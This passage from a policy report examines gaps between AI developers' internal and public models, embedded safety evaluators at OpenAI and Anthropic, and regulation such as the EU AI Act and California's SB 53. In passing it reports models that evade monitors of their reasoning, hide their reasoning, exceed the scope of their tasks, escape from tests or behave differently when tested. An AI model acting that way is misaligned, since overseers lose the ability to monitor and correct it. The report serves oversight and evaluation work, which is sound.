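| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A sufficient margin of safety |

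A model counts as L3 if it reaches that level in even one area. If DeepSeek can't establish the margin, it may delay the release, release a different version or restrict some abilities. It could still sell access to the model on its own servers. The policy doesn't withhold the weights of any specific model, and DeepSeek says it will not abandon open weights.

When DeepSeek tests models it may release for download, it plans to switch off the protections of its online service, because downloaders won't have them. These tests should reflect what a downloader gets much more closely than tests of the public chatbot would. They may still underestimate the risk, because they leave the model's trained refusals in place, and a downloader can remove those cheaply. Testers would get a better estimate if they also fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests.

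The margin also has to allow for later improvements in elicitation. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the harness. If someone found a similar gain in a dangerous skill after DeepSeek had published a model's weights, DeepSeek could add a filter or shut the model down on its own servers, but it could not take back the weights.

The levels are relative to other companies' models. Publishing a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already free to download, so it makes sense to set looser requirements for L1 models. But the same weights could be L3 this year and L1 next year, once others have released stronger models, without becoming any less dangerous. The rating also depends on which scores DeepSeek uses for closed models. For example, a new model that completed half of OpenAI's exploit requests would score far above the public version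 of GPT-6 Astra and far below the version for vetted defenders.

Outsiders may find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the policy as requiring only an "internally documented" margin of safety for the most capable models. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgment. The article also cites an October count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety-test results for about 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek could make its policy much more credible by publishing the test results for the first L2 or L3 model it considers offering for download, whatever it decides.

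## How much capability is used only inside the developer?

Internal deployment is a developer's own operational use of a model, whether or not the public can use it. It includes having the model write training code, run experiments or search the company's software for flaws, but not pre-release testing alone. The users may be employees or automated agents that work for hours on their own. Under the definition of deployed capability, they are another class of user, usually the best served.

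A developer's staff may have newer weights, looser safeguards and far more computing time than the public. OpenAI's researchers spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, and some spend more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One day at $600 costs as much as 30 months of ChatGPT Plus. This spending shows how heavily the researchers use AI, but some of it may go on models that the public also has, so it doesn't measure how much they use unreleased models.

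Access also varies inside a company, since a developer may confine a new model to one team or one kind of work. In August 2026, four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's rollout, OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements, described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), included isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access. Monitors also read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and could trigger a security response.

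### The time gap

The time gap is how long outsiders wait for a model that the developer already uses. The capability gap is how much better the developer's best model is than the best one the public can use. A company could hold back a slightly better model for a year or a much better one for a week, so neither gap is a reliable measure of the other.

Claude Mythos has the best-documented time gap. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a late June 2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, dates the first internal deployment to February 24. All the intervals below depend on that date.

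| Event (2026) | Date | Days since first internal deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview | April 7 | 42 |
| The public gets Fable 5 | June 9 | 105 |
| The public gets Fable 5 back after the suspension | July 1 | 127 |

The lag between internal use and public release would usually be given as 105 days, but that generously counts Fable 5 as the release of Mythos. Staff used an early version of Mythos in February, whereas Fable 5 has the weights of the later Mythos 5. The essay counts Mythos as still unreleased after four months. That is close to the truth for people doing security work, such as penetration testing, with an ordinary account, because Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. A web designer, however, waited 105 days for roughly what Anthropic's staff had.

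For other models, we can calculate only a minimum gap. OpenAI's staff were working with Astra by August 7 and the rollout began on September 3, so the gap was at least 27 days if some of that work was operational use and not just testing. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported at the time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) still describes the OpenAI model behind hundreds of mathematical proofs as unreleased. If this is the same model, its gap had reached at least 49 days and was still growing.

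The average time between a model's first internal use and its release should include models that are still internal. Suppose a company releases one model after 30 days of internal use and another after 60, and has used a third for 200 days without releasing it. The average for the two released models is 45 days, but the average for all three is already about 97 days and still rising. If an evaluator counted only released models, a developer that stopped releasing its strongest models would appear to have a short gap.

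### The capability gap

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an estimate of how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Once a company releases a model, though, outsiders can estimate what the gap was before the release. On June 8, the day before Fable 5 came out, the strongest Claude model available to the public was presumably Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's June results, Mythos 5 beat it by 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 6.1 points on the hard questions of BioMysteryBench and 9.1 points on HealthBench Professional. If Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos 5 on June 8, those were the gaps between internal and public capability on these tests.

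This method only works for models that are eventually released. If companies hold back the models that worry them most, it misses the largest gaps. It also compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's own released models, and the gap may be smaller for a customer who can buy from several developers.

Part of the gap between internal and public capability comes from safeguards. Suppose staff can use an internal model to solve 70 of 100 tasks, while the public model could solve 60 without safeguards but solves only 50 with them. The gap is 20 points, 10 from the newer model and 10 from safeguards. If the company released the newer model with safeguards that blocked ten tasks, the public could solve 60, and a 10-point gap would remain.

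A developer could report a gap without releasing anything. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a metric of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. If a developer published the perplexity of its newest internal model and the best public one, on the same text divided into the same tokens, readers could at least see whether the gap between them was growing. But perplexity would be a poor guide to what staff can do with the model, because a base model hasn't had the training that makes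 it useful as an agent, and perplexity doesn't reflect the harness or the safeguards.

Finished work is better evidence of what an internal model can do. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for over 150 years. He produced the proof with the help of a research version of Claude. Exame (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities say they have formally verified the proof.

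A checked proof is more convincing than a company's benchmark table because nobody has to trust the company or see the model. It is still hard to use one to measure the gap between internal and public models. Alpöge works for Anthropic, according to Mills, and the result combines his skill, the model's and the computing they used. A fair comparison would give the best public model the same problem, the same amount of computing and an equally good mathematician. Researchers also choose which successes to announce, so even 722 manuscripts don't give a success rate without the number of problems the model tried.

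### What staff and companies said in November

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Mills names none of these sources, and the companies' own statements are narrower.

| Claim | Basis |
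| --- | --- |
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Unnamed sources |
| Some models may never be safe to release | Unnamed sources |
| The most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning | Unnamed sources |
| New safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases | OpenAI spokesperson |
| OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria | OpenAI document of November 18 |
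| Anthropic delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security | Anthropic spokesperson |

Two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real, but weaker evidence of how capable the unreleased models are, since "far more powerful" is reported without a test or a number. Employees who want a slowdown have a reason to talk to reporters, and a reputation for astonishing unreleased models may help a company with investors.

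OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives some support to the claim about hidden reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as reporting that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has been released, so the problem probably isn't confined to unreleased models.

The history of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 shows that an unreleased model is not necessarily unreleasable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after news of the decision. Without scores for both models, it is unclear whether this release gave the public all of GPT-6.1's capabilities. Exame stresses that the GPT-6.2 releases are separate from the systems under debate, and that neither company has announced a general halt.

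In its system card, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the danger levels in the company's safety framework. The wording leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier. If one had, OpenAI's researchers could speed up AI research with a model that outsiders could not yet examine.

### What an auditor can see from inside

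Researchers had already raised the concern that unreleased models can be dangerous before these cases. METR published a post on it in January 2025, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, published a primer on governing internal deployment later that year. At the time, outside evaluators typically got a finished model shortly before launch.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before the final version exists, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

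The third problem can bias results in an unexpected direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The tests still ranked the models usefully, but an auditor needs records of real use to measure the actual rate of misbehaviour.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June from outside OpenAI. It had the final model through an API, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). This was plenty for measuring trained capability, but METR could learn little from it about what OpenAI's own agents had been doing. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

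Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can in principle watch a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to employees, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to an employee's.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's own agreement.

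| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls in training, testing or internal use | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, access to approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then OpenAI's monitors | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records for that run |
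| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire | The model's internal calculations during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

None of the four is assigned to measure how far ahead OpenAI's internal models are. They study alignment and safeguards, which matter more for safety, but the public may not learn from them how large the capability gap is. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on a closely related quantity, how much AI automation speeds up capability growth inside a developer. Such an assessment would be a natural addition.

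Publication rules differ by assessor. Transluce controls its own report but is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI can also ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users twice as often as any public model, it could report this to the committee but not to the public.

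Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest and how redactions limit its conclusions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though some will be published as the project goes on. Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work.

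*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for software flaws, but the delay may make a measurement of internal capability out of date by the time it appears.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation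 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The restrictions matter most for claims that something never happened. One claim in Apollo's pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and finds no attempt. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 attempts in a million sessions. If reviewers recognize only half of the attempts they read, the limit rises to 600. The result also covers only the sessions Apollo could sample from, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits access to particular claims, models and periods.

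On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo's right to describe these limits is valuable because an inconclusive report that clearly explains why is much more informative than a clean report that omits the conditions of the test.

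More access would not solve everything, because outside researchers can still have more material than they have time to review. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people have four months, which should help, but they also have more to examine.

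Anthropic's equivalent goes further for one evaluator, METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

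Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Reuters also reported that both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although a source said Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

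### Does delaying release hide capability?

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from the public can increase risk. When a company uses a model internally to do AI research and build a stronger successor, the model's goals may shape the successor's. If the internal model is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, a safety check before the successor's public release comes too late. Meanwhile, the public, governments and most safety researchers have only an older model to work with, which leaves them with less warning and ability to respond. The author therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

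Anthropic accepts part of this. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. But some of Mills's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies for good and selling products built with them, which would make the gap permanent.

One objection to release is that a public model may help someone attack a hospital's network or work on a biological weapon, while a delay gives defenders time to patch. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term but considers the medium-term effect unclear. It says the largest drawback of release may be that it helps rivals do AI research faster, either by using the model or by training on its outputs. It tentatively concludes that the benefits of release outweigh the drawbacks.

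The essay's case is strongest for models that a company uses heavily for its own research and keeps secret. Mythos fits this description only partly, because Anthropic announced it on April 7. For the last 63 of the 105 days, the public knew about the model and dozens of organizations were using it. According to the essay, such limited access misses most of the benefits of a full release. This is plausible when the benefit is discovering what a model can do, since thousands of users will try things that 50 partners won't.

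Release also reveals less than the essay assumes when the public version has strong safeguards. Someone who tested Fable 5 on exploits in June learned mostly about Opus 4.8. For the most dangerous skills, evaluators with access to the unrestricted model can learn more than the whole public can from the restricted one, if they are allowed to publish what they find. A developer with a good reason to delay a release could still announce when internal use began, what the model is used for internally and how it scores against the best public model. A date and a few scores would rarely help an attacker or a competitor, though some other details might.

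## What can regulators and auditors require developers to show?

Most of what outsiders know about deployed capability is what developers chose to publish. Regulators can compel some disclosure, but what they learn depends on what the rule covers. A rule based on training compute applies in the same way before and after a developer retunes a classifier, even though retuning can change the deployed capability. Regulators can also restrict who may use a model, which can cut off whole countries without anyone measuring what the model does.

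The table sorts the main instruments by what they apply to. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

| The rule attaches to | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | EU presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| Training compute | California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ operations | In force |
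| Training compute | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Training compute | Federal FRONTIER Act, above 10²⁶ operations | Bill in Congress |
| The model | EU evaluations of general-purpose models | In force, enforceable since August 2 |
| The model | Government vetting under the US executive order of June 2 | Voluntary |
| The deployed service | EU duty to monitor a model after release | In force |
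| The deployed service | SB 53 reports at release | In force |
| Internal use | SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use | In force |
| The user | US export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted June 30 |
| The company | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |

SB 53 appears three times because compute determines which developers it covers, while other provisions determine what they must report.

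### Training compute as a trigger

A compute threshold covers a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In an analysis written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives three reasons why the number of operations used in training has become a weaker guide to capability.

Some training improves a model far more per operation than other training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI thinks that o1 was GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which probably used less than 10% as much compute as the original training, though OpenAI has confirmed neither point. A model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could improve by a similar amount and still stay just below a threshold of 10²⁶.

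The second is that the usual count leaves out some of the compute developers use. When a small model is distilled from a large one, for example, the count typically includes only the small model's training. DistilBERT, a distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If that ratio held at the frontier, a model distilled from a teacher trained with 10²⁷ operations would need only 3 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The ratio comes from a small, old model, so this is only an illustration.

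Epoch AI's third reason is that a deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how much compute it uses to answer. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same weights, and therefore the same training compute, but in different harnesses.

Safeguards add a fourth reason, since no compute threshold can distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

Compute still has advantages as a trigger. A developer allocates most of it before training begins, an auditor can check it afterward, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch AI also expects the strongest models to keep coming from the largest training budgets. A threshold can help a regulator decide which developers to question, but the regulator needs other evidence to find out what customers can do with the models.

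### A licence rule for two models

The June 12 directive restricted access based on who the user was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic, not the users, needed a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

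The letter cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

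Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter covered both "sending or taking" a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. Under that wording, Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to serve an American working in Paris, as Axios' account implied. The regulations don't count lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons, so a German engineer with permanent residence in Ohio would not have been one.

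Permission to serve a model is no evidence that the model is running:

| Date (2026) | Licence needed to serve Fable 5 to a US citizen in Ohio | Licence needed to serve it to a German in Berlin | Fable 5 running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 10 | No | No | Yes |
| June 20 | No | Yes | No |
| June 30, after the government lifted the controls | No | No | No |
| July 2 | No | No | Yes |

The answer for the customer in Ohio never changed, yet she lost the model along with the customer in Berlin.

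Licence status was also a poor guide to risk. According to Mayer Brown, the second letter, dated June 26, exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but didn't address exemptions for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff therefore formally needed a licence to use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, but not Mythos 5.

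The Commerce Department's authority to do this was doubtful, because a user who sends a prompt never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

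The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the regulations let foreigners inside the United States receive compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

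The law has since changed, mainly for hardware. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 removed a separate control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control dated from January 2025, and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce it. The new rule restricts chips and servers, including some remote use of their computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Since BIS now claims authority over rented chips, it may well claim authority over rented models again.

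### What the European Commission can obtain

The EU has the strongest legal powers to find out what a model does. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

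The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, allows the Commission to request access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

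The article on access does not mention safeguards, but these provisions probably cover a version without them. If employees can use such a version, the Commission can ask for the same access. A classifier is also a technical constraint. One that diverted three-quarters of the tasks, as Fable 5.1's did on SRE Bench, would ruin a test of trained capability. To test deployed capability, the Commission needs the safeguards on. It has to state the conditions of access in its decision, so it could ask for access both with and without safeguards.

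The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging while the Commission runs its tests, which keeps the developer from learning the questions. But the developer could still give a known government account better service than ordinary customers get. To measure deployed capability, the Commission should run part of each test through accounts it has bought anonymously.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. The news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code's safety chapter is more detailed than the Act. For each model, signatories give the AI Office a report describing the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ. With some exceptions, they also promise to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They update the report when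 their reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its first formal requests went out on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, which is the part closest to deployed capability. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

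The answers left gaps, so on November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Even when developers are required to report incidents, they can't report those they have missed.

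In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories similarly complain that the rules' most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission could use its Article 92 powers to make such checks if it hired enough people.

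The regulator may have trouble finding outside experts. When it appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI for embedded evaluation. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the people who know a developer's systems best will often be those whose independence is easiest to question.

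The public may learn little from these requirements. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission declined to comment when asked which model versions were available in the EU, so even if it knew, a European customer or auditor could not get the answer from it.

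### American laws and promises

California's SB 53 relies on publication instead of inspection. A developer that releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one must publish the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish this information in a system card.

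| What the rule can obtain | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access with safeguards off | Promised to independent evaluators under the Code, probably available to the Commission on request | None |
| Internal use | Information on request | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Updates after a change | When the case for accepting the risks weakens, and normally every six months for the strongest models | When the developer releases a substantially modified model |
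| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Outside checks | External evaluators, and evaluations by the Commission | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part |

The summaries on internal use go to the state's emergency services office. They come closer than anything else in American law to disclosing internal deployment, but they cover risk and need not include the date internal use began or a comparison with the public model.

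New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Two California bills dealt with auditors. In their 2025 versions, state-approved private bodies would certify developers under SB 813, and AI auditors would have to register under AB 1405.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States are most likely to learn about deployed capability through requirements in these areas.

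Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements could open internal deployment to outside checks. However, her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was still unpublished in late November.

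The other federal instruments are voluntary. The June 2 executive order set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times. The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. An auditor appointed under it could check a company's figures for each access tier, but the Accord is not legally enforceable.

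After the events of June, "voluntary" is not quite the right word for Anthropic's commitments. Steptoe, a law firm, writes that Fable 5's return came with conditions under which Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic presents its promises as commitments, which include giving government testers early access to both new models and their safeguards. Testers need access to both to compare trained and deployed capability. A company that has just lost its best product for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to keep such promises, even if no statute requires it. But other developers made no such promise in June, and the public has no right to see the test results.

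### Fable 5 on three dates

From six entries, a regulator could have learned most of what Fable 5 offered the public on June 10, June 20 and July 2. The record below combines Anthropic's statements with outside tests.

| Entry | June 10 | June 20 | July 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Fable 5, with the same weights as Mythos 5 | None | Fable 5, with no announced change to the weights |
| Safeguard version | Launch classifiers and a hidden limit on frontier AI development | None in use | New cyber classifier, visible fallback for frontier AI development |
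| Tiers | Public: Fable 5. Selected partners: Mythos 5 | Neither model in any tier | Public: Fable 5. Approved US organizations: Mythos 5 |
| Fallback share | Under 5% of sessions on average, but about 40% of questions on GPQA Diamond | Not applicable | Not published, probably higher for coding |
| Test set-up | GPQA Diamond: 93.2% with fallback, 55.6% with refusals as failures | No test possible | APEX-SWE: 54.8% with the new classifier |
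| Change log | Released June 9 | Suspended June 12 | Restored July 1 with a new classifier |

The name "Fable 5" would have been the same in the first and third columns. An engineer debugging a live system would probably have noticed the drop that Mercor measured. Steptoe's columnist had seen the model balk at patent questions that involved drugs, and after its return he found it "even touchier than before". This is one lawyer's impression, but a log of safeguard versions would have let him check it.

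The July column also needs to include price and access route. For a customer who used Claude only through a cloud platform, the correct entry for July 2 may have been "none" or "with errors".

The rules in force at the time would have produced only part of this record. SB 53 covered the model, its release date and the general restrictions on use. Under the Code of Practice, developers were to describe the versions and their safeguards to the AI Office, but not to the public. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act. No rule required developers to report a fallback share, but Anthropic published one as an average over all users.

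The change log would have had the largest gap. The duties to update apply when a model is substantially modified or the case that its risks are acceptable weakens. Anthropic's new classifier made the service safer without changing the model's weights, and the suspension removed the risk from public use. A lawyer could reasonably argue that neither event required an update. Rules that require updates when risk grows can miss a loss of capability, even one that matters greatly to customers.

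If the same events happened now, the Commission could obtain far more, but it would have to know what to ask for.

| Entry | Required without a request | Available to the Commission on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Yes, published | Yes |
| Safeguard version | Partly, in the Code's confidential report | Yes |
| Tiers | Partly, in the same report | Yes |
| Fallback share | No | Probably, if relevant to compliance |
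| Test set-up | Summaries of risk tests | Yes, or the Commission can run its own test |
| Change log | Only for some changes | Probably, if the developer kept one |

Customers' records could fill some of the gaps. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in June to record when they lost access and which substitute model they used, and to check their software for hidden routes to either model. A regulator could reconstruct the June 20 column from a few such records, but only if the customers knew which model they had. Steptoe notes that the provider of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, says the product runs on Claude but doesn't name the model, so a law firm using it could not have filled in even the first row.

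### Objections

Developers can reasonably worry that disclosure will help competitors, especially if it includes weights, source code or details of training. The EU regulation restricts what the Commission may disclose from its proceedings, and the outside experts who evaluate models must also keep trade secrets confidential. If another company facing a fine wants to see unredacted documents from the file, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

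The objection is weaker for the six entries above. A competitor can measure a rival's fallback share with an ordinary account, as Vals AI did, and can see when a model goes offline.

A detailed description of a classifier would help attackers get past it, but a version number and a monthly fallback share reveal almost nothing about which requests get through. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only the totals.

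Access to weights is a more serious problem, since every additional copy is another target for thieves. The regulation lets the Commission reduce this risk by testing on the developer's own machines. If the Commission also uses its power to switch off logging, the developer can't see the test questions, but it also can't tell whether someone has stolen an evaluator's credentials. An independent party could hold sealed logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

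**Privacy.** A developer can calculate a fallback share from counts, without anyone reading a conversation. Counts can still identify people when a group is small. If only three organizations in a tier work on viruses, a sudden rise in biology fallbacks may reveal what one of them is doing. Developers could merge or omit groups with fewer than, say, 20 organizations. The regulator would then know least about the smallest tiers, which often have access to the most capable models, so it should receive the full figures for those tiers confidentially.

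Rules about users threaten privacy more than rules about the service, which don't require records of each user's nationality. To comply precisely with the June directive, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of everyone who used the model, including people with everyday requests such as help with a recipe.

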